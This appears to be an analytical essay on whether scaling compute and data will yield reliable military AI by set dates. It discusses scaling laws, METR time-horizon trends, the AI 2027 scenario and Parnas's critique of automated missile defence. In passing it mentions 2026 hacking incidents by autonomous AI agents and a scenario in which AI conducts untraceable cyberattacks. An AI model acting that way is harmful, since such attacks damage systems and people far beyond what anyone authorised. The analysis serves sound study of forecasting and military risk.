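# Forecasting military AI: will more compute and data deliver reliable systems by a set date?

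## What is being forecast when military AI is given a date

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for work that would normally need human intelligence. The US Department of Defense (renamed the Department of War by the Trump administration) includes recognising patterns, learning from experience, making predictions and taking action in such work, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The department had reported 378 separate uses by February 2026.

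Officials, companies and analysts often attach dates to military AI. In the Department of War's (2026) strategy memorandum of 9 January, its secretary, Pete Hegseth, predicted that AI would "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade". He gave seven flagship projects six months to reach a first demonstration, and told the department's AI office to arrange for new commercial models to reach the force within 30 days of public release. How useful such a date is depends on what should have happened by then, which forecasters often don't specify.

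### How a model is made and run

A model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a photograph or a question into an output such as a label or an answer. Developers train the model on examples instead of writing its rules themselves. When an output is wrong, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make it less wrong.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages in training general-purpose models. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they adapt the model to a purpose, either with a smaller set of chosen examples or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. An army might add its own labelled pictures at this stage to help a general model recognise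 armoured vehicles. Inference means running the finished model.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, and engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Data means the examples a model learns from. Scaling means improving a model by enlarging it and giving it more training data and compute, without a new kind of method. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, larger training runs produced most of the progress of the past decade, but since early 2025 more of the gain has come from post-training and from letting models calculate for longer before they answer. Both use compute but are not quite scaling in this narrow sense, so a forecaster who extends a compute curve needs to say which kind of compute the curve tracks.

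Most such curves describe frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. A common measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate such as 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. Much military AI is very different from a frontier model. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that the phrase "military AI" covers systems so different that a criticism of one often does not transfer to another. The same seems true of forecasts. A trend in language models that run in data centres is weak evidence about a small vision model on a drone.

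### A ladder of uses

It helps to arrange military uses of AI by the consequences of an error. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of public attitudes in nine countries, sorts them by whether they involve lethal force and by how much of the decision people delegate to the machine. Whether a person can catch an error also matters for forecasting, and that requires time to check the output and something to compare it with.

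Paperwork and logistics are the least demanding uses. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a US Army chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, that tells recruiters which waiver an applicant needs, and a Pentagon team's tool that has cut one reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. A wrong answer from the chatbot wastes a few hours, and a recruiter who doubts it can check the manual. Errors in logistics are more serious. Some spare parts take two to five years to buy and deliver, according to a Defense Logistics Agency official's conference remarks in MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI*, so a bad prediction of demand may go unnoticed until the part is missing. Wood and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure often destroys an aircraft's data along with the aircraft, so software that predicts when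 aircraft need maintenance has the least data on the failures that matter most.

The next kind of system is image recognition software, which marks vehicles, buildings or ships in satellite pictures and drone video and directs analysts to them. The best-known case is the Pentagon's Project Maven, which dates from 2017. The software can miss a launcher or put a plywood decoy on the map as a tank. An analyst can catch the decoy by looking at the picture, but a missed launcher is harder to catch because nothing prompts anyone to look. Errors tend to become more common under distribution shift, when the conditions a model meets in use differ from those it was trained on. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, describes how US Marines fooled a surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees.

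Target nomination software goes beyond identifying an object, such as a truck, and proposes that it is worth attacking. Public knowledge of the Israeli military's Lavender system comes mainly from reporters who interviewed Israeli intelligence analysts. By their account, which Wood and colleagues summarise, Lavender scores people on their phone and messaging patterns, social media connections and changes of address, and flags those with the highest scores for possible lethal action. A mistake can kill someone who was no threat. An officer can reject a nomination, but checking a score means going back to the material behind it, and developers are now promoting their tools as fast. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, reports on one such product. People also tend to accept a computer's output without enough scrutiny, which psychologists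 call automation bias. All the uses described so far are decision support, in which software sorts information or proposes options and a person decides.

In cyber operations, the software may act by itself as an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal with tools such as a web browser or a command line, under little supervision. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that US Army Cyber Command has "mapped out" an entire network-protection team of agents, though this describes a design and not necessarily a working team. A defensive agent that misreads ordinary traffic could cut off a headquarters in the middle of an operation, and an offensive one could damage computers far from its target. If the agent has to wait for approval, a person can catch such errors, but the agent loses some of the speed that made it attractive. These errors are often easier to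 reverse than a mistaken strike, because administrators can restore the network.

When jamming breaks a drone's radio link to its pilot, only a model on board can keep the drone on course. Running a model on the drone, vehicle or radio itself, instead of in a data centre, is called edge computing. Steckler reports that the top object-detection models on such devices perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions. In the limited form of onboard autonomy, a pilot picks the target and the software flies the last stretch. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An error may waste a cheap drone or hit an ambulance, and often nobody can catch it because the person who would step in has lost the link to the drone.

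Course-of-action planning determines, for a whole operation, which units go where, in what order and with what supplies. One of Hegseth's seven projects, Agent Network, is to cover everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", the kill chain being the steps from finding a target to attacking it. The Marine Corps is testing agents that help battalions and smaller units make decisions when they have lost contact with higher command, according to Report's *В США намерены расширить внедрение ИИ в боевые системы* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a GAO review. A flawed plan can lead to the loss of a battalion, and although staff officers may have time to examine a plan, they have no known correct answer to check it against because the battle has not happened. Checking is even harder when systems learn by playing millions of simulated wargames. Wood and colleagues note that such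 systems may find moves that no human would consider and that no human can explain.

Strategic AI, the highest level, advises on or makes decisions about campaigns, escalation or the conduct of a whole war. An error could start or lose a war. Leaders would often have time to refuse the advice, but they would lack a way to know it was bad, because each crisis happens once and nobody sees how the alternative would have gone. In the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a Harvard study group warns that relying too heavily on AI for such decisions risks unintended engagements and unpredictable escalation.

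### Four dates that forecasts run together

Even once a forecaster has named the use, "ready by 2030" could refer to four different events. One is a first demonstration, in which the system does the task at least once in front of an audience. Another is reliable performance. Reliability is the share of attempts, under the conditions of real use, in which a system does what is required. How high that share must be depends on the use. A recruiters' chatbot that is right 95% of the time is probably worth having. A target-nomination system with the same record that makes 1,000 nominations a day would give its officers 50 wrong ones daily.

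The next stage is fielding, which means putting the system into regular use in military units. The last stage is a measurable effect on the outcome of fighting, in territory, losses or the length of the war.

Forecasts for the same military AI system can give different dates and all be right, because each may refer to a different milestone: a successful test, reliable performance in harder conditions, deployment or an effect on the war. Suppose an army orders a guidance module that lets a small drone find enemy howitzers after it loses its radio link. In 2027 the module hits nine out of ten targets on a sunny test range, and newspapers report that the army has the technology. In smoke and rain, among plywood decoys, it hits only four out of ten, and the engineers need until 2030 to get back to nine. Production, crew training and spare parts take until 2032. By then enemy gunners have learned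 to hide their howitzers in barns, and the enemy doesn't start losing guns faster than it can replace them until 2034, after drone units have changed their tactics.

Real programmes show gaps of this size. Steckler gives the example of the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter for which the US Navy awarded a contract in 2012. It flew a year later, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019, and in 2024 decided to get rid of it. The missile defence system THAAD got a contract in 1992, began tests in 1995 and reached the field in 2008. Both are large pieces of hardware, and cheaper systems can move faster. LUCAS, a low-cost attack drone, was flying in combat less than a year after its maker won a contract in summer 2025. So forecasters have no standard delay to add to the date of a demonstration.

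Policy can also bring fielding forward without making systems reliable any sooner. Hegseth's memorandum lists testing and evaluation among the areas in which the department must "eliminate blockers", and it rates the risks of moving too slowly above those of "imperfect alignment". The *International AI Safety Report*, which drew on evidence published before December 2025, found that developers could reduce failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require, and that pre-release test scores did not reliably predict performance in real use.

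US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, with AI speeding up the targeting. Steckler judges that the faster strikes did not bring strategic success. This is one analyst's reading of a recent war, and we can't know how the war would have gone without the software. But it shows that a system's effect on the outcome can remain in dispute even when the system is heavily used.

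Most official targets concern the earlier events, such as a first demonstration within six months or delivery within 30 days of public release. The Pentagon also plans to have an Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports further deadlines for setting it up. The command could open on time with poor equipment. The officials in charge seem aware of this, since they have promised that its systems "will not be declared ready on paper", but none of these targets sets a date for reliable performance or for an effect in war.

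### The chain behind a date

Anyone who reads the arrival of dependable, war-changing AI off current trends is committed to five claims:

1. Compute and data keep growing on trend.
2. Capability, meaning what models can do at their best, grows with them.
3. Reliability follows capability.
4. Armed forces field the result.
5. The result matters in war.

The probability that the whole chain holds by a given year is the product *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅, where each factor is the probability of that link given that the earlier ones hold. If every link has a probability of 80%, the chain has a probability of about 33%. At 90% per link, it has a probability of 59%. These equal values are arbitrary, and conditioning on the earlier links can matter a lot. If generals would rush to buy any system that had proved reliable, then *p*₄ is high and the total falls less than a list of five doubts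 would suggest.

Variable delays between contract and use also make the date uncertain. LUCAS took less than one year, while THAAD took sixteen. Even if compute grows smoothly and a forecaster can predict to within a year when a capability will appear, the date it enters use is still uncertain by that whole range.

If a link breaks, the outcome could still come, but there is no longer a reason to think that the trend can be used to predict the date. Better training methods could raise capability while compute stalls. An army fighting for survival may field cheap systems that fail often and still gain from them. Ukraine has cut its approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, and a soldier told Steckler that if something goes bad "we simply stop using it".

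There are three competing views of the chain. The first is that growth in compute and data will drive progress in the other links, so AI that armed forces can rely on for planning, targeting and strategy will arrive at about the time current trends indicate. The second, which Steckler's work supports, is that trained systems fail in war because enemies keep changing the conditions, and that military institutions determine how quickly whatever still works is adopted. The third is that the date depends on the supply of advanced chips, most of which come from Taiwan, home of TSMC, the largest foundry (a company that manufactures chips designed by others).

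## The case that more compute and data will deliver by a date

In 2012 a team at the University of Toronto trained an eight-layer neural network to recognise images, and it clearly beat the best earlier systems. The researchers expected to improve their results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". (GPUs, or graphics processors, are the chips on which most AI models run.) *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, draws a general lesson from this result and later ones. The paper says that wherever people can measure success at a task, "deep learning will solve it if provided with enough computing power and data". Deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI, trains networks with many layers. Measuring success requires either examples of right answers, such as labelled pictures,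 or a score, such as whether the system won a game.

Pruet and colleagues add that people have put a great many problems that humans solve by thinking into this form. For an armed force that accepts both points, the way ahead looks fairly simple. Developers can label pictures of tanks, simulated battles have winners, and a break-in to a computer network either works or fails. Once developers can score a task, the remaining questions are how much compute it needs and when that much will exist. Pruet and colleagues themselves decline to predict dates, and they acknowledge that progress so far has favoured problems with clear right and wrong answers.

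Others do give dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the US research institute RAND Corporation, uses the term "scaling maximalists" for people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the late 2020s or early 2030s. AGI here means systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026".

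Pruet and colleagues observe that mathematics, coding, writing and other skills have tended to improve together, so a general model that gets better at code may also get better at planning. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), as Sarma and colleagues summarise it, that a sufficiently capable system could remove obstacles to its own adoption by adapting to the organisation around it and learning on the job. If so, fielding becomes easier as capability grows, and the conditions that must hold for a date to be met are less independent than they look.

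### What the scaling law predicts

Forecasters can use compute as a guide to progress because of a regularity called a scaling law. The best-known version comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who in 2022 trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted an equation to the results:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

*L* is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. *N* is the number of parameters (weights), and *D* is the number of tokens the model trains on. *E* is the loss that would remain however large *N* and *D* became. The second term is the loss added by having too small a model, and the third is the loss added by having too little data. The researchers estimate *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* from the training runs.

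Hoffmann and colleagues got some of these constants wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected equation, which has the same form, is *L* = 1.82 + 482/*N*^0.348 + 2085/*D*^0.366. The original constants implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used to train their own model, Chinchilla.

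Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, its size penalty is 0.082 and its data penalty 0.075, for a loss of about 1.97. Multiplying both the parameters and the data by ten shrinks the penalties to 0.037 and 0.032 and lowers the loss to about 1.89. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, training takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each training token. The larger model therefore needs a hundred times the compute, about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 6 × 10²³.

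This hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 4%, which raises the geometric mean of the probability the model gives to the correct next token from about 13.9% to 15.2%. Another hundredfold increase would lower the loss by only about 0.04 more. A scaling maximalist would reply that no model can get its loss below *E*, and that the part training can remove has fallen by more than half. That reply is fair, since models have gained a wide range of abilities while their loss fell slowly.

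The law also shows why compute alone is not enough. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and training tokens. When the exponents *a* and *b* are about equal, as researchers have found, the best ratio of tokens to parameters barely changes as compute grows, so data has to grow as fast as models do. Whether enough data about war exists is a separate problem. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter applies only to a developer who wants the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A developer who wants a small model that needs little compute to run, such as one for a drone, does better with far more training data per parameter.

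A lower loss does not guarantee a military capability. *L* is an average over every token in a large body of mostly ordinary text. A model can lower it by improving at French grammar and chemistry without getting better at telling a missile launcher from a decoy. One wrong digit in a grid reference adds almost nothing to the average, but it could direct artillery fire onto friendly troops. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about intelligence in general, that the link between loss and what people want to forecast is unclear. So forecasters also need direct measurements of what models can do.

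### Compute, and a speed-up that compute doesn't explain

The growth of compute is the firmest part of the case. Sarma and colleagues estimate that compute for frontier models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Pruet and colleagues report that the largest models now use more than ten billion times the training compute of the largest in 2010, which works out to more than fourfold a year. At four- to sixfold a year, the hundredfold increase in the worked example takes about three years.

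Such a curve can yield a date. Pruet and colleagues cite an economic model from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. In that model, world productivity doubles within three years if AGI needs a training run only 2,500 times larger than the largest so far. If the largest runs keep growing by a factor of four to six each year, one of that size is 4.4 to 5.6 years away, which from early 2026 means 2030 or 2031. The arithmetic is sound, but nobody knows whether 2,500 is the right number.

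Capability has recently grown faster than this picture suggests. One common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated Anthropic's internal research for 11 weeks and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

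This finding favours early dates, but it makes the compute curve a worse guide to dates. A forecaster who had extended that curve in October 2025 would have missed the acceleration. The cause of the acceleration is also in some doubt. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology commentator Ramez Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive, but self-reports like these deserve little weight. In an earlier METR experiment that Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

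### Time horizons

METR also publishes the trend that forecasters quote most, the growth of time horizons. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete a set of tasks, and records how long they take. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve relating the length of a task to the model's chance of success. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A 12-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, measured by how long they take people, rather than how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that models usually finish several times faster than people do.

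*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January, METR (2026) used a larger set of 228 tasks to estimate a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, GPT-5 of 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 of 320 minutes. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026.

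Forecasters should treat the shorter doubling times with some care. When METR changed its task set, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, which steepened the trend without any change in the models. The new set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of these and estimated the rest.

The scale may be uneven as well. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the same 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon was an hour. Some of the rapid growth since 2023 may reflect this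 unevenness.

Cyber operations are the military work that most resembles these tasks. METR's set includes cybersecurity tasks, and a computer can check whether an attack has succeeded, so the trend should carry over better to cyber operations than to planning a campaign. Agents have also operated outside the laboratory, and The Indian Express mentions several high-profile hacking incidents involving autonomous AI agents in 2026.

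A real network attack is a long chain of steps, and the UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated attack with 32 steps. If each step succeeded independently with the same probability, a model with a 90% success rate per step would complete the whole attack about 3% of the time, and a model with a 98% rate would complete it about 52% of the time. In real attacks the steps are not independent, and an agent can often retry. Even so, steady improvement on single steps could produce a sudden jump in complete attacks, with little warning for someone who tracked only complete attacks.

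On 20 November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that includes longer and more open-ended tasks. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

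For military forecasts, whether a computer can check the result matters more than any change in the doubling time. A computer can check whether a cyber attack worked, but choosing a course of action for a brigade is more like designing a good test, because someone has to judge the result without a known right answer.

### From twelve hours to a working month

Suppose a commander wants an AI that can do a month of a staff officer's work, about 167 hours. If the horizon is *h* hours now and doubles every *d* months, the wait is *d* × log₂(167/*h*) months. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon has to double 3.8 times to reach 167. At one doubling every four months, about the recent pace, this takes 15 months, until May 2027. At the older pace of one every seven months, it takes 27 months, until May 2028.

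Those dates are for a model that fails half the time, which nobody would rely on in combat. METR also publishes 80% horizons. Naam reads the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, as 4 hours in early 2026. From 4 hours, the wait is 22 or 38 months. If the true figure were 3.1 hours, the wait would be 23 or 40 months. The comparison probably understates how much requiring more reliability lengthens the wait, because Mythos Preview is newer and stronger than the model with the 12-hour horizon.

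METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. The shape of METR's curve still allows a rough guess. Measured in doublings of task length, the 99% point on that curve is 3.3 times as far from the 50% point as the 80% point is. If a model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, or two doublings lower, its 99% horizon is about 6.6 doublings lower, or roughly a hundredth of its 50% horizon. Such a model, if it completes 12-hour tasks half the time, would complete 7-minute tasks 99% of the time.

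| Horizon in early 2026 | Success rate | Doublings to 167 hours | Wait at 4 months per doubling | Wait at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 50% | 3.8 | 15 months | 27 months |
| 66 hours (top of METR's range for the same model) | 50% | 1.3 | 5 months | 9 months |
| 5 hours (bottom of that range) | 50% | 5.1 | 20 months | 35 months |
| 4 hours | 80% | 5.4 | 22 months | 38 months |
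| 3.1 hours | 80% | 5.8 | 23 months | 40 months |
| 7 minutes (rough guess) | 99% | 10.4 | 42 months | 73 months |

The second and third rows use METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which Lee gives as 5 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving METR few tasks that could establish its upper limit. METR now warns that it can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours with that set. The forecast date for AI completing tasks that take a person a working month ranges from July 2026 to January 2029, depending on the true value within the interval and the doubling time. Requiring 99% success instead of 50% delays the date by two to four years.

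The kind of task matters at least as much. Naam compares METR's measure with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own researchers use AI. After his adjustments, models handled tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because METR's task lengths reflect people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it well may work up to ten times faster. Even after allowing for a tenfold difference, the benchmark estimates are still three or four times as long.

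A forecast that starts from 16 minutes in October 2026 would reach one working month 37 or 65 months later, in late 2029 or early 2032. Even those dates may be too early, because Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

Defenders of the trend can reasonably reply that, under exponential growth, a factor of 33 is only about five doublings, so a gap that looks enormous delays the date by 20 months at the faster pace. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, though from very different starting points and with weaker data. If military tasks follow the same pattern, a forecaster needs one good measurement of the starting point and can use the growth rate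 from other domains.

Critics doubt that forecasters can safely apply METR's trend to military AI. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists limits that METR's own researchers had acknowledged. A computer scores every task, no task involves another autonomous agent, and few penalize mistakes or require the model to ration scarce resources. War has all the features these tasks lack, most importantly an opponent. Military AI might still improve at the same rate, but nobody has published a time-horizon series for military work.

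### How the dated claims have turned out

Several forecasts can now be checked, wholly or in part. The best known is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Inference Magazine's review, also titled *AI 2027*, lists the scenario's main dates. In the scenario, an AI that can do any coding task as well as the best engineer arrives in March 2027 and makes AI research 5 times faster. A superhuman researcher arrives in July 2027 and makes it 25 times faster, and artificial superintelligence arrives in April 2028 and makes it 2,000 times faster.

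None of those dates has passed, but the period covered by one supporting forecast is almost over. The scenario's analysis expected horizons to grow during 2026 from 4 hours to 2 years and 7 months. In working time, this is about ten doublings in a year, or one every five weeks. The forecast assumes that each doubling is easier than the last, because a model that can work for an hour can do many such hours of work in a row. Actual growth has been far slower. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimates from Anthropic's index that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This estimate is inferred, not measured, but it would have to be too low by a factor of about 100 for the forecast to be right.

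The scenario has forecast the speed of AI research more accurately. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges that the doubling METR found at Anthropic means reality is several months ahead of *AI 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) So the scenario was slightly too slow on research, even though it was much too fast on the long horizons that were supposed to speed that research up. Research sped up anyway, with people still directing it.

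Simple extrapolation has fared better. Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that agents might handle week-long projects by late 2026 or early 2027 if the faster trend continued. If Todd's estimate is right, agents can now handle projects of roughly that length. Anthropic forecast in March 2025 that "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". That period still had a few months left in November 2026. METR found that people remain in control of Anthropic's research and that models still fail at tests of judgement, which suggests that the forecast had not yet come true.

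Cautious forecasters have also been wrong, because they underestimated how much AI would speed up research. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, Zvi reports, and METR's staff had not expected a large acceleration. The record so far does not support *AI 2027*'s prediction that each doubling would take less time than the last, and it gives little support to forecasts that progress would slow down.

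### From capability to military advantage

All of this concerns what models can do. Explaining how a more capable model would change the balance of power requires a separate argument, which has a few versions.

In *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, the country whose AI first takes over AI research improves its systems faster than its rivals, so even a small lead becomes decisive. If research runs hundreds of times faster than before, a lead of a few months matters a great deal. The most advanced AI in *AI 2027* "could help with defense R&D, conduct untraceable cyberattacks on China", and win the arms race.

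Inference Magazine's reviewer makes two objections to this argument. The first is that AI research depends on experiments, which need compute, and the scenario leaves each of its 200,000 automated coders only about 25 high-end chips for experiments. The reviewer therefore expects superhuman coders to make research 1.2 to 3 times as fast, instead of 5 times. METR's finding of about 2 times, at a company that has no superhuman coder yet, suggests that the low end of this range is too low. The second objection, which seems stronger, is that new weapons enter a world with nuclear deterrence and an existing balance of power, so better technology does not automatically let one side dictate terms.

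Pruet and colleagues describe slower routes, one of which is science. They imagine that from 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines advance ten times faster, so that by 2040 the field has made a century of progress. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles, and their value depends on staying hidden. Before the last one first deploys, sensing technology would be fifty years beyond what planners had expected it to face at the end of its service life.

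More compute could also give a military advantage by increasing planning depth, the number of successive decisions that a planner can reliably think through. If a tempting advance leads to disaster only at the eighth decision, an enemy whose software plans ten decisions ahead could lure in a staff whose software plans only six ahead. Going from seven to eight decisions would then matter far more than going from five to six, so a modest lead in compute could give a sudden advantage. But Pruet and colleagues define planning depth under realistic noise and time pressure, so they assume the reliability that a forecaster of military AI has to establish.

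How suddenly the advantage arrives also affects the risk of war. If AI improves gradually with more resources, a country that is behind loses little by waiting, but if it improves in jumps, that country has a reason to attack before the leader makes the next jump. Pruet and colleagues don't claim to know which case holds, and they concede that AI has not yet changed the foundations of any nation's power. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told them in an interview that the military effect depends mainly on "the assimilation process".

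The scientific route is probably the strongest part of the military case for scaling, because it requires much less of the AI. If a model proposes a hundred new materials for a submarine detector and one of them works, the model has been very useful, since engineers can test all hundred in a laboratory before anyone's life depends on them. But this doesn't support the forecast about planning, targeting and strategy, because a country could gain a great deal from AI in its laboratories and still have none that its commanders could trust in battle.

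### How far forecasters disagree

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have become much earlier, but they still differ by decades. Sarma and colleagues collect the main ones. The median forecast on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. In a large 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, compared with 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier. The scaling maximalists expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, earlier than most of these forecasts. Naam notes that the leaders of the AI Futures Project have revised their forecasts but still expect very rapid progress soon.

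Part of the spread comes from differing definitions. When the 2023 survey asked about the full automation of labour instead, the median moved from 2047 to 2116. Metaculus has to specify a checkable test, which usually makes the target easier and the forecast date earlier.

Experts disagree even when the question is precise. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the panel put the probability at about 81% or more, and another quarter put it at about 30% or less. Experts would probably not agree more closely about AI in war, where success is harder to define exactly than in mathematics.

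Sarma and colleagues are especially critical of models that derive a date from compute. The most influential, which Ajeya Cotra published in 2020, estimates how much calculation a human brain performs and when developers will be able to afford a comparable amount. It gave a median date of about 2050, and later analysts who put newer trends into such models got dates around 2030. Estimates of the brain's calculation differ by factors of hundreds or more, and modest changes to them shift the forecast by decades. The model also assumes without proof that a computer with as much compute as a brain would be as capable as one. Better algorithms may matter more than better hardware, and they are hard to predict because companies keep many of them secret.

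The same review credits these models with stating their assumptions, so critics can see exactly where they disagree, and it accepts that compute trends have real predictive value. But it objects that no one has independently replicated the models or tested them rigorously, although governments and investors already act on the results. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to treat the early arrival of AGI like a war over Taiwan, as a contingency to prepare for even if they think it unlikely.

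## The case that war and military institutions set the pace

Even if compute and time horizons keep growing as forecast, armed forces may not have reliable AI by the date those trends suggest. War may destroy the conditions in which trained systems work. An army also has to buy a new system, learn to use it and change how it fights, which can take longer than building it. The classic statement of the first argument dates from the 1980s, when the United States considered letting computers run its defence against nuclear missiles.

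### Parnas's case against automated missile defence

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked scientists for the means to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme nicknamed Star Wars, followed. Its planners imagined satellites and ground-based rockets shooting down Soviet missiles, with computers running the battle because people would be too slow. An intercontinental missile burns its engines for a few minutes and then releases warheads and decoys, which coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. Once they re-enter the atmosphere, the defence may have only 40 seconds left.

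David Parnas, a software engineer who had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft, sat on the panel that advised SDI on computing. He resigned in June 1985. Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, explained why he thought nobody could build software for this job that deserved trust. Four premises carry most of his argument:

- **The enemy's weapons are unknown.** The software has to tell warheads from decoys, but nobody can be sure what either will look like before the battle. Programmers have to assume something about them to decide how often a sensor takes a reading and which signals to discard as noise. If the enemy changes its decoys on the day, those assumptions become errors.
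- **Nobody can test the system realistically.** Even small changes to aircraft software go through ground tests and then flights that come close to battle conditions, and bugs still turn up in combat. No country can rehearse a nuclear attack on itself.
- **There is no time for repairs.** Military software becomes reliable because people fix it in the field. Programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks. A nuclear war might last 30 to 90 minutes.
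- **The software must work the first time.** Companies usually release a program when the rate of new errors has fallen to a tolerable level, and users find the rest. A missile defence has no such period of trial and error.

Parnas gave a mathematical reason for testing software. If a bridge holds at 10 tonnes and at 20, an engineer can be confident about 15, because small changes in load produce small changes in stress. A program has an enormous number of separate states and no such continuity, so one that handles 10 targets and 20 targets may still fail at 15. He also doubted that the system could survive damage. Designs meant to keep working when parts fail had succeeded only where the failures were predictable, unlikely and independent, and an attacker would make sure they were none of these.

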